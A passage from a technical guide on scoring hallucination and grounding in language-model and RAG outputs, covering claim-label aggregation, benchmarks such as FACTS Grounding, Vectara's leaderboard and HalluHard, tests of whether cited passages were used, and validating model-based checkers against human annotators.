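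It is therefore better to remove mistakes before recording disagreement. For each disputed claim, the annotators should show each other the text they relied on and say whether they stand by their labels. If one annotator withdraws a label, the claim gets the other one. If both stand by their labels, the team can mark the claim ambiguous, as VeriGray's annotators do, and keep both labels. Wrong labels also distort the scores of automatic checkers (see the section on models as labellers), so this review is most valuable for claims that will be used as test data.

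The team should save the original votes as well as the final labels, and calculate agreement from the original votes, because annotators who have discussed a claim are no longer judging it independently. FaithBench's final agreement figures therefore can't be compared with figures from people who worked alone.

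## Turning labels into hallucination and grounding scores

To turn labelled claims into a score, a team has to decide what to count, what to divide by, and what to do with responses that contain no claims. Different decisions can produce very different scores from the same labels.

Hu and colleagues calculate RefChecker's rates in two steps. Suppose a model gives *N* responses. Let *C*<sub>i</sub> be the number of claims in response *i*, and let *C*<sub>i</sub><sup>y</sup> be the number of those claims with label *y* (entailed, neutral or contradicted). The rate of label *y* within the response is

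$$r_i^y = \frac{C_i^y}{C_i}$$

The model's overall rate is the average over all responses that contain at least one claim:

$$r^y = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^y \cdot \mathbf{1}(C_i > 0)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(C_i > 0)}$$

Here **1** has the value 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A response with no claims is usually a refusal, so RefChecker has a separate abstention rate:

$$r^{\text{abstain}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(C_i = 0)}{N}$$

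The table applies the formulas to four invented responses.

| Response | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted | Entailed share | Strictest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80% | Contradicted |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | Neutral |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | Entailed |
| D (refusal) | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The average entailed share, which describes a typical response, is (80% + 50% + 100%) / 3, or 77%, and the abstention rate is 25%. Pooling the claims from all the responses describes a typical claim instead, and gives 13 of 16, or 81%. The gap is wider for neutral claims, which make up 20% on average but 12.5% of the pool, because response B has only two claims and one of them is neutral.

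Some teams want a single score that still distinguishes neutral claims from contradicted ones. Hu and colleagues suggest giving an entailed claim 1 point, a neutral claim 0 and a contradicted claim −1. Responses A, B and C then score 0.7, 0.5 and 1, for an average of 0.73. Teams can choose other weights, and a hospital might reasonably deduct far more for a contradiction.

The strictest-label rule gives a response the worst label of any of its claims. It flags two of the three answers, A and B. If only contradictions count, it flags only A.

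### What each score rewards

The strictest-label rule favours short answers. Suppose that 97% of a model's claims are entailed and that its errors are independent. A response with 4 claims then has an 89% chance of containing no errors, and one with 20 claims has a 54% chance. Real errors tend to cluster, so the actual difference is probably smaller, but a model can still improve this score by making fewer claims, even if its error rate per claim stays the same.

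Shares of claims have the opposite weakness, because correct claims dilute a serious error. A response with one wrong dose and 49 correct statements is 98% entailed. Pooling also lets a model raise its score by padding its responses with correct claims. If response A repeated ten more facts from its source, the pooled share would rise from 81% to 88% with the same errors.

Copying wording from the context is the easiest way to satisfy a strict annotator, and it helps a response score well under all of these rules. Hu and colleagues measured how many of the one- to four-word phrases in each claim-triplet also appeared in the context, and found that triplets with more copied wording were more likely to be entailed.

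Refusing difficult questions can also raise a score. If the model had refused the question it answered in response B, its average entailed share would have risen from 77% to 90%, but its abstention rate would have doubled to 50%. Readers therefore need both figures.

The abstention formula can miss a refusal. "The documents do not give a casualty figure" is a claim about the context, and an extractor may keep it. If the documents lack the figure, the refusal is then counted as an answer that is 100% entailed. The formula can also mistake an answer for a refusal when the extractor fails and returns no claims. Labelling refusals directly is safer than inferring them from an empty list.

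### RefChecker's results with and without context

As mentioned earlier, contradictions fell from 25% of claims without context to 13% with retrieved passages and 6% with clean ones. These figures are averages for seven models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

Neutral claims also became much less common when models had context. Annotators labelled 1,818 of 3,319 triplets neutral without context (55%), 436 of 3,420 with retrieved passages (13%) and 368 of 3,994 with clean ones (9%). The first figure is partly a result of the method, because models without context answered from memory and annotators then compared their answers with a Wikipedia paragraph that the models hadn't been given. Any true detail missing from that paragraph counted as neutral.

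Hu and colleagues also took the 100 examples for each setting from a different set: search questions, questions with retrieved web pages, and tasks such as summarisation. The decline therefore reflects the change of task as well as context.

They also chose difficult examples. For each setting, they collected answers from four models to 1,000 random examples, had one of those models look for hallucinations, and kept the 100 examples where it found the most. Ordinary questions would probably have produced lower hallucination rates.

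The questions used with retrieved passages were limited to those where at least one passage contained the answer, so that models would not decline to respond. The 13% therefore reflects how models handled irrelevant text around a passage that contained the answer. It excludes cases where no retrieved passage did, which are common in practice and have to be diagnosed differently.

### Locating a fault in a RAG system

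A RAG system can go wrong when it retrieves passages, when the model reads them, or when the model adds information that isn't in them. The labels help locate the fault only if you also check whether the retrieved passages could have answered the user's question.

| Label or outcome | The passages could answer the question | The passages could not answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | No fault, if the answer is complete and the passages are correct | Retrieval failed, and the answer is faithful but misses the point |
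| Neutral | The model added something from memory or made it up | Retrieval failed, and the model may have filled the gap |
| Contradicted | The model misread a passage or preferred its memory | Retrieval failed, and the model also misreported what it had |
| Refusal | The model overlooked the answer or was too cautious | Retrieval failed, and the model was right to refuse |

A neutral label doesn't show whether retrieval or the model needs fixing. Suppose a system retrieves the Gettysburg passage and the model writes that the battle resulted in over 50,000 casualties, a neutral claim. If the user asked how many casualties there were, the system should have found a better passage. If the user asked when the battle took place, retrieval worked and the model added a detail that wasn't in the passage. The claim, the passage and the label are the same in both cases.

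A team can check whether the passages could answer the question by applying the same labels to a reference answer, which is a correct answer prepared in advance. Rehman and colleagues include this check in ragR as "context recall". If the passages don't support the reference answer, they are missing important information, regardless of what the model wrote. Without a reference answer, an annotator can read the question and the passages and judge whether the passages are enough to answer it.

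A useful passage may also be present but far down the list. ragR's "context precision" measures this. Let *v*<sub>k</sub> be 1 if the passage at rank *k* is useful and 0 otherwise, and let *P*<sub>k</sub> be the share of useful passages among the first *k*. For *K* retrieved passages,

$$\text{CP} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k P_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k}$$

If only the first and fourth of five passages are useful, the score is (1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75. Adding any number of useless passages after the fourth wouldn't change the score, so a high score doesn't mean the model received little irrelevant text.

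These checks don't reveal every cause. Low context recall doesn't show whether the retriever missed a document or the collection never had it, so someone has to search the collection. The model may have produced a neutral claim from memory or by guessing, and looking the claim up shows only whether it is true. A contradiction may occur because the model misread the passage or because it used its memory instead. Changing the passage and asking again can help distinguish those two causes, as described below.

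### How FACTS Grounding scores whole responses

FACTS Grounding is a Google benchmark in which models answer requests about a supplied document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 prompts, about half of them kept private so that developers can't train on them. People wrote the requests, and each prompt instructs the model to use only the document. Documents average about 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. Each document is suitable for its request, so a low score points to a problem with the model rather than with retrieval.

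The benchmark counts a response as accurate only if every claim that needs support has it. A single neutral or contradicted claim makes the whole response inaccurate, and the score doesn't show which kind of error it was.

Jacovi and colleagues noticed that a model could score well under this rule by being vague. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this response, but the response doesn't answer the question. Language models therefore also judge whether each response addresses the request. Responses that don't are "ineligible" and count as inaccurate.

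With *J* judges and *N* responses, let *g*<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if judge *j* finds response *i* fully grounded, and let *e*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the response is eligible. The score is

$$F = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{ij}\,e_i$$

In the first version, a response was ineligible only if all three judges rejected it. This rule removed the worst evasions but probably let some mild ones through. The eligibility check lowered the average scores of the nine models tested by 0.4 to 2.9 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

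For version 2, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts but changed the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The table shows some of its results from December 2025. All of these models now have successors.

| Model | FACTS Grounding v2 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
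| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

The 95% confidence intervals are about two points either way for most models, so the second, third and fourth places are effectively tied. These intervals account only for the choice of prompts, not for the judges' mistakes. On 320 responses that people had also rated, the judges matched the human rating only 76% and 72% of the time.

Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page of developer-reported results, lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro under version 1, nearly 14 points above the figure in the table. The new judges and their revised instructions could explain much of the gap, though the preview may also have differed from the final model.

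Readers also need to check whether a FACTS figure is the grounding score or the overall FACTS Score, which averages grounding with three other benchmarks that test answers about images, from memory and through web search (Google DeepMind, 2025). Gemini 3 Pro came first overall, but three of the models above beat it on grounding.

### How the Vectara leaderboard scores summaries

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs a leaderboard for summaries. Each model summarises the same private collection of articles, and Vectara's own detector, HHEM, gives every summary a score between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's summaries that count as hallucinations, excluding articles it did not summarise. A separate answer rate gives the share of articles it did summarise.

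The detector scores each summary against its article without first listing claims, so the result doesn't show which claims were wrong or how many. The cut-off also discards the detector's confidence. A summary that scores 0.49 counts as a hallucination and one that scores 0.51 doesn't, although the scores are nearly equal.

Many models were bunched near the top of Vectara's old hallucination leaderboard. According to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, a summary of Vectara's announcement, the collection of articles has grown from 1,000 to more than 7,700 and now includes longer and more complex texts on subjects such as law and medicine. A model's hallucination rate can therefore be higher on the new collection than on the old one even if the model is no worse.

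DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a directory entry from May 2026, lists HHEM-2.3 as the detector and more than 100 models. Anyone quoting a rate should give the versions of both the detector and the collection.

Every model receives the full article, so the leaderboard measures faithful summarising and not retrieval. A model with a low hallucination rate may still do badly in a RAG system that often supplies the wrong passages.

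### How HalluHard checks cited sources

In the benchmarks above, the judge has the text that the model received. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) instead requires models to find or remember their own sources and cite them. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers.

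For the first three subjects, the judging process works claim by claim:

1. A language model extracts claims that come with a citation.
2. A second model searches the web for the cited source and related evidence, in up to five rounds.
3. The system downloads the pages, including PDFs, and selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text.
4. A judge decides whether the cited work exists with the details given, and whether it supports the claim.

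A claim is a hallucination if it fails either part of step 4. For example, one model claimed that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited a real paper about SimpleQA. The reference is correct, but the claim fails the content check because the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Checking only that the paper existed would have missed this error.

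The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of extracted claims that the system could verify. To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions per subject and sampled up to five claims from each answer. Sampling keeps one long answer from dominating the result, but a model can still improve its rate by making only safe, general claims.

Programming answers rarely have citations, so the judge flags a whole programming answer if it includes a package, import or function call that doesn't exist. The average across all four subjects therefore mixes shares of claims with shares of answers.

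| Model | Average rate, all subjects | Reference failures, research questions | Content failures, research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 38.2% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

The last two columns overlap, because a claim can fail both checks. Web search nearly eliminated invented references on research questions but left many claims that the cited papers didn't support. The models date from late 2025, and the questions are deliberately difficult, so the rates don't predict how often a current model hallucinates in ordinary use.

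Fan and colleagues distinguish retrieval errors from hallucinations, but the hallucination rate they measure can't fully separate the two. The judge reads the full text of a paper, whereas the model may have seen only a search result because it couldn't open the PDF. If the model then guesses what the paper found, the guess counts as a hallucination only if it's wrong.

One mistake may also count several times, because between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers appeared again later in the conversation. A team calculating a confidence interval should therefore resample whole conversations rather than individual claims.

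The next table shows how much these methods differ on the four responses from the start of this section. We assume that every judge is perfect, that the responses suit each benchmark's task, and that response C answers its question.

| Method | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Average entailed share of three answers | 77% entailed, 25% abstained |
| FACTS Grounding | Accurate responses out of four | 25% accurate |
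| Vectara | Flagged summaries out of three | 67% hallucinated, 75% answered |
| HalluHard | On average, 2 hallucinations in 11 sampled claims | 18% hallucinated |

The same responses can thus have a hallucination rate of 18% or 67%. A published rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows its unit and how refusals were treated.

### Support is not the same as use

An entailed claim has support in the context, but the model may not have taken it from there. For example, a model can give the dates of the Battle of Gettysburg that it learned in training, without using the retrieved passage, and then cite the passage, which happens to agree. The label "entailed" is still correct, and so is the citation in the sense that a reader can use it to verify the dates.

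This may not matter to a reader who only wants to verify a fact, but it matters more when documents change. If a company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a model that had been answering from memory will keep giving the old figure. No one could have predicted this error from the model's perfect grounding score before the change.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test where answers come from by editing the passages:

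1. They find a value, usually a date, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages.
2. They replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including the titles. They skip cases where the question also contains the value.
3. They ask the model the same question again.
4. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages. If it gives the original value, it used its memory. They discard answers with neither value, and most answers with both.

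For Gettysburg, they might change 1863 to 1891 throughout the passages. A model that still answered 1863 would be relying on its memory.

They ran the test on 800 questions with five retrieved passages each, using six small open models.

| Model | Parameters | Answers from memory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
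| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

The four models with at least 3 billion parameters still included a citation in 89% to 100% of the answers they gave from memory. That is close to the rate for answers that came from the passages, so a citation did not show that the model had used its sources.

The share of answers from memory depends heavily on the edit. The 14-billion-parameter model answered from memory 8.5% of the time when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 13.3% with their usual change of 18 to 40 years, and 17.6% with a change of 120 to 200 years. Some models probably processed the edited passage but rejected its date as implausible. The test counts this as answering from memory, although the model might have relied on the passage if its date had not been changed.

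The test can also miss reliance on memory. A model may answer from memory when the passage agrees with it but follow the passage when they conflict. In 220 cases, the 7-billion-parameter model could give the original value without any passages, and in 191 of those it still followed the edited text. This doesn't show which source it used before the text was edited.

In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave the false value along with the true one and a warning that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Three annotators checked 120 of this model's answers, and their majority verdict matched the automatic result 83% of the time. Most disagreements were over answers that followed the passage but included such a warning.

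An earlier version of the experiment left the passage titles unedited. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could therefore say 2029 in its text, and a model that took 2016 from the title appeared to be answering from memory. Correcting the titles roughly halved the measured rates. Anyone repeating the test should check for other places where the original value remains.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify answers from memory with entailment models, but the models did no better than chance. They conclude that checking for support is "structurally blind" to the problem. This is true for ordinary, unedited passages, which can fully entail an answer from memory, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate it well. The edited passage gives 1891 and the answer from memory gives 1863, so the correct label is contradicted. The entailment models missed a changed number that a careful annotator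 would have caught.

Abbas and colleagues got better results by comparing how strongly the model predicted the disputed value with and without the passages. Given one random answer from memory and one from the passages, this method ranked the answer from memory as more suspicious about 79% of the time, on average. But answers from memory were so rare that most of the answers it flagged were false alarms. The method also needs the model's word-by-word probabilities, which developers of closed models generally don't provide.

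A team can test its own system by changing a few prices, dates or limits in copies of its documents, asking the usual questions, and labelling the answers against the edited text. Answers that give the old values are labelled contradicted and show where the model doesn't follow its sources. The edits should be plausible, such as changing a refund period from 30 days to 21, so that there is no good reason to reject them.

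## Using models to assign the labels, and checking them against people

The clinicians who labelled statements for VeriFact spent nearly two and a half minutes on each one. A team that wants to score every answer its system gives can't spend that long, so it uses a checker, a model that reads the claim and the context and assigns the label. Even good checkers err more often in one direction than the other, and a team can find out which only by comparing the checker's labels with people's.

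### Two kinds of checker

One kind of model is a classifier trained on NLI pairs. It takes a context and a claim and gives each of the three labels a probability. The software then picks the most probable label or, if only entailment matters, accepts the claim when the probability of "entailed" passes a threshold such as 0.5. These classifiers are small and need little compute. Their training pairs determine what they count as entailment, so a team can't change a rule about outside knowledge or reported speech without retraining the model.

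The other kind is a general language model with a prompt that defines the labels. A team can rewrite the definitions in minutes, but each label costs more and the results depend on the prompt's wording. Some checkers fall in between, such as MiniCheck, a language model that its developers trained further to check claims.

In 2024, Hu and colleagues compared the two kinds on RefChecker's 11,000 human-labelled triplets. The figures below are averages over the no-context, retrieved-passage and clean-context settings.

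| Checker | Kind | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-NLI | Trained classifier | 76.6% | 55.9 |
| AlignScore | Trained classifier | 78.9% | 59.5 |
| GPT-4 | Prompted | 74.8% | 59.8 |
| Claude 2 | Prompted | 52.0% | 36.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Prompted | 69.4% | 46.6 |
| Mistral 7B with an added classifier | Trained on the model's internal states | 81.3% | 60.8 |

The best small checkers matched GPT-4. The accuracy and macro-F1 columns differ so much because most triplets are entailed, so a checker can be accurate overall while doing badly on the other two labels. With one worked example in its prompt, Mistral 7B labelled 81% of the triplets from retrieved passages correctly, but its macro-F1 on them was 42.

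By 2025 the strongest prompted models had moved ahead, at least on summaries. Ding and colleagues tested checkers on VeriGray, excluding sentences with no factual content and the classes for outside knowledge and ambiguity. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful sentences that a checker accepts and the share of unfaithful sentences that it flags. Guessing gives 50%.

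| Checker | Kind | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful sentences flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieval | Prompted | 83.6% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5 | Prompted | 82.5% | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 79.3% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| Lynx 70B | Trained for checking | 66.1% | 38.7% | 54.2% |
| MiniCheck 7B | Trained for checking | 60.8% | 25.7% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Prompted | 60.4% | 21.3% | 90.1% |

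The best checker accepted about 95% of the faithful sentences but missed 28% of the unfaithful ones. Nine in ten of DeepSeek-V3's flags were right, but it missed nearly four-fifths of the errors, and most teams need to catch errors more than they need to avoid false flags.

The test probably overstates GPT-5's performance a little. GPT-5 was one of five models whose disagreements with the human labels prompted a second look at those labels. In addition, the version with retrieval searched web pages that the annotators had saved, whereas a checker in ordinary use would have to find such pages itself.

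GPT-5 with retrieval is more dependable on the sentences it labels explicitly supported. A team that accepts only those sentences covers more than 60% of the total, and fewer than 4% of the accepted sentences are hallucinated.

Trained classifiers can still outperform prompted language models when a team has enough labelled examples of its own. In the SciHal 2025 shared task, teams labelled claims from a research assistant's answers as entailed, contradicted or unverifiable against the abstracts of scientific papers. The organisers supplied 3,592 labelled claims for training and 500 for testing. One entry, *From RAG to Reality* (2025), reports that a classifier trained first on NLI data and then on the task's claims did better than prompted language models.

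Chen and colleagues found a less consistent advantage for trained models. They trained Mistral 7B on each dataset's own examples and compared it with a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The trained model's F1 for detecting hallucinated answers was higher on RAGTruth (0.67 against 0.62) but lower on TRIVIA+ (0.66 against 0.69).

### Contexts that are too long

Many trained classifiers accept only a few hundred tokens at a time, which is why Hu and colleagues split long references into pieces, as described earlier. A common way to combine the results is to keep the highest entailment score from any piece. If the pieces are *D*<sub>1</sub> to *D*<sub>n</sub>, then

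$$P(\text{entailed}) = \max_{j} P(D_j \models c)$$

Checking a claim against each piece of the source separately works only when one piece supports the whole claim. For example, the claim that the athletics championships had previously been awarded without bidding depends on a sentence about Eugene and another about Osaka. If those sentences are in different pieces, neither piece entails the claim.

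Splitting also makes a false contradiction more likely. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a conflict in 2% of irrelevant pieces, and a single flagged conflict is enough to label the claim contradicted. With 20 irrelevant pieces, the chance of at least one false conflict is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%, if the errors are independent.

Training data can also weaken a checker's results. Hu and colleagues trained their Mistral-based checkers on paragraphs of under 100 tokens, but retrieved passages can be thousands of tokens long. They suggest this mismatch as a reason for the checkers' weak results on those passages.

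RT4CHART (2026), from the paper that introduced RAGTruth-Enhance, tries to avoid the losses from splitting. It divides an answer into claims and checks each one first against parts of the context and then against the whole. It labels the claim entailed, contradicted or baseless, and traces the label back to the words in the answer, so a human reviewer can go straight to the disputed phrase.

A prompted model can usually read the whole context at once, but it may not read all of it equally well. On TRIVIA+, every checker did worse on long contexts:

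| Checker | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| The same judge with three worked examples | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on TRIVIA+ | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The longest context is 94,000 characters, or roughly 24,000 tokens. That is well within Claude 3.5 Sonnet's limit, so the judge's lower F1 doesn't come from missing text. The judge may have overlooked evidence, as people do in long documents, but the human labels are probably less reliable on long contexts too. F1 also depends on how many answers in each group are hallucinated, so the size of the drop is only a rough guide.

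Some methods can't handle the longest contexts. ReDeEP, which uses a model's internal activity to detect hallucinations, could not process 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ responses. A team that reports a score for such a method should say how many answers the method skipped and how long they were.

### Neutral claims and the checker's memory

A checker is supposed to ignore world knowledge, and Claude 2 was very bad at this. Hu and colleagues counted the labels it gave to the 2,622 triplets that people had labelled neutral.

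| Setting | Neutral triplets | Called contradicted | Called entailed | Called neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 1,818 | 1,304 | 313 | 201 |
| Retrieved passages | 436 | 339 | 88 | 9 |
| Clean context | 368 | 187 | 165 | 16 |
| All | 2,622 | 1,830 | 566 | 226 |

Claude 2 recognised fewer than one in eleven neutral claims. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the model's reliance on its own knowledge. A developer who used Claude 2 to count contradictions would have concluded that the models under test constantly misread their sources, when most of the claims counted as contradictions were missing from the source.

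VeriGray provides the nearest evidence from newer models, and it shows the opposite error. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and three other models definitions of all the classes, including Out-Dependent, which covers sentences that are true only with outside knowledge. The models seldom used that class and mostly labelled such sentences as supported by the document. With retrieval, GPT-5 was right more often when it assigned the class, but it didn't find more of the sentences that belonged there.

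Both results could arise because the checkers consult their memory. VeriGray's Out-Dependent sentences are true, so a checker's memory would tend to confirm them. RefChecker's neutral claims came from responses to questions and tasks that the team had picked because models often seemed to hallucinate on them, so many of the claims were probably false and would conflict with a checker's memory. This explanation is untested. GPT-5 may well be better than Claude 2 at labelling false additions neutral, but the VeriGray result covers true additions and so doesn't show whether it is.

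A team can test its checker on a few true and a few false statements that the context doesn't mention, and see which labels it assigns. It also helps to have the checker quote the text that supports each entailed claim. Software can then confirm that the quote appears in the context, though a person still has to judge whether it is enough to support the claim.

### The Helsinki experiment: two criteria, seven judges

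The wording of a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Valjakka and colleagues showed this with 300 short questions and their reference answers, taken from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions need several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions). Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered each question, giving 900 answers.

One annotator labelled all 900 answers by the factual-correctness rule described earlier, which allows true additions. By this standard, 45% of Llama's answers, 38% of Gemma's and 51% of Mistral's were hallucinated.

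Seven language models then judged the same answers under two prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and prohibited the use of outside knowledge. The correctness prompt followed the annotator's rule and specified that a detail doesn't count as a contradiction just because it's missing from the reference. The table gives each judge's kappa with the annotator, first under the faithfulness prompt and then the correctness prompt.

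| Judge | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 → 0.78 | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.02 → 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.63 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.54 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.39 → 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.76 | 0.69 → 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.46 → 0.62 | 0.38 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.48 | 0.38 → 0.61 | 0.21 → 0.43 |
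| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.23 → 0.47 | 0.28 → 0.22 |

GPT-5.4 changed the most. On Llama's answers, it raised 110 false alarms (flags on answers the annotator had accepted) and missed one hallucination with the faithfulness prompt. With the correctness prompt, it raised 20 false alarms and missed 13 hallucinations. With the faithfulness prompt, it also flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral answers that the annotator had accepted.

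The correctness prompt was also longer and had a decision tree, so Valjakka and colleagues tested whether the extra structure explained the gain. They wrote a short version of the correctness prompt and a structured version of the faithfulness prompt, and ran all four prompts with GPT-5-mini. Over all 900 answers, kappa was 0.71 for the short correctness prompt and 0.74 for the structured one, compared with 0.41 for the short faithfulness prompt and 0.31 for the structured one. The criterion explained the gain, and adding structure lowered the faithfulness prompt's agreement with the annotator.

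Another test, mentioned earlier, measured how much the additions to the core answer contributed to false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that two annotators had both accepted and had a language model delete everything except the core answer, without changing the remaining words. After a human check, they dropped two failed extractions. The average length fell from 48 words to 16. Using the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the 138 full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Forty-five flags disappeared and four new ones appeared. Elaboration therefore caused many, but not all, of the false alarms.

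These flags are false alarms only by the standard of factual correctness. One question was about the former US president known for supporting the charity Habitat for Humanity. The reference was "Jimmy Carter", and the answer added that Carter was the 39th president. That is true, but the reference doesn't entail it, so a judge applying a faithfulness rule should flag it.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that faithfulness prompts fail to measure faithfulness. GPT-5.4's low kappa may mean that it followed the rule as written, and Claude Opus 4.7's high kappa may mean that it accepted true additions despite the instruction. Nobody labelled the answers for faithfulness, so the data can't show which judge applied that rule better. The result gives RAG teams a reason to validate each judge separately, since two leading models of the time (both now have successors) applied the same short definition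 very differently.

A trained classifier had the same problem, but worse. Valjakka and colleagues gave T5, an 11-billion-parameter NLI model, the reference as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model's kappa with the annotator was 0.05 or less on all three sets, and at least 98% of its errors were false alarms. Choosing the best threshold for each set raised kappa to only 0.22 to 0.40.

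Passing a few clear examples shows little more than that a judge can follow the rule in principle. All seven models passed a check with six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true addition. But Llama-3-8B, using the same correctness prompt, then missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers.

Here too, agreement with the annotator depended on answer length. The three best judges disagreed on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A validation set of short answers would make the judges look much more reliable than they are on long ones.

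### Human and model judgments at TREC

Testing a faithfulness rule requires people to apply it too. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing human judges with GPT-4o on whether cited documents support the sentences that cite them, using three levels of support. The answers they judged covered 36 topics and came from 45 systems submitted to the RAG track at TREC, a series of evaluations organised by NIST.

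People's labels matched GPT-4o's in 56% of cases when they judged from scratch, and in 72% when they started from GPT-4o's label and corrected it where necessary. Some of the increase may come from people noticing evidence that GPT-4o had found. But people also tend to leave a plausible suggestion alone, so agreement after editing is weak evidence that a checker is right.

When another person independently judged cases where GPT-4o and the original human judge disagreed, that person agreed with GPT-4o more often. The human labels contained errors, so a 56% match with them is a poor estimate of GPT-4o's accuracy.

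The scale measures degrees of support, so the study can't show how well GPT-4o separates contradicted claims from neutral ones. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the track's 2025 edition moved to longer, multi-sentence questions, so the 2024 percentages may not apply to newer models or to the 2025 questions.

### Testing a checker on labels from a model

Using one model to label the data for testing another can save the expense of human labels. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this on TRIVIA+ by scoring several detectors against a language model's labels for the answers, then scoring the same detectors against human labels.

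| Detector | F1 on the model's labels | F1 on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge with three worked examples | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Prompted judge with an automatically improved prompt | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on human labels | 0.71 | 0.66 |

On human labels, the four detectors score within 0.03 of one another. On the model's labels, the two prompted judges seem far better than the others, probably because they were largely being compared with their own answers, so mistakes they shared with the labels counted as correct. The model's labels were 74.9% accurate, exactly the accuracy of the basic prompted judge, and both variants in the table use versions of that judge's prompt.

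Using more models to assign the labels helps only if they make different mistakes. In the Helsinki experiment, the commercial judges given correctness prompts had an average kappa of 0.78 with one another, which was higher than any judge's average kappa with the human annotator. A majority vote among such judges could look conclusive and still repeat the errors they share.

Errors in human labels also distort a detector's score, sometimes by lowering it. Chen and colleagues changed 15% of the human labels in three ways and scored the basic judge again. Its F1 fell from 0.69 on the original labels to 0.61 after random changes. It fell only to 0.65 when they substituted dissenting annotators' real votes at random, and to 0.68 when they substituted the votes of particular annotators. Annotators tend to disagree on hard cases, which the judge often got wrong anyway, whereas random changes also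 mislabel easy cases that it had got right.

Noisy labels did less harm in training than in testing. Mistral 7B's F1 fell from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64, depending on the kind of noise. A team with few human labels should therefore reserve them for testing.

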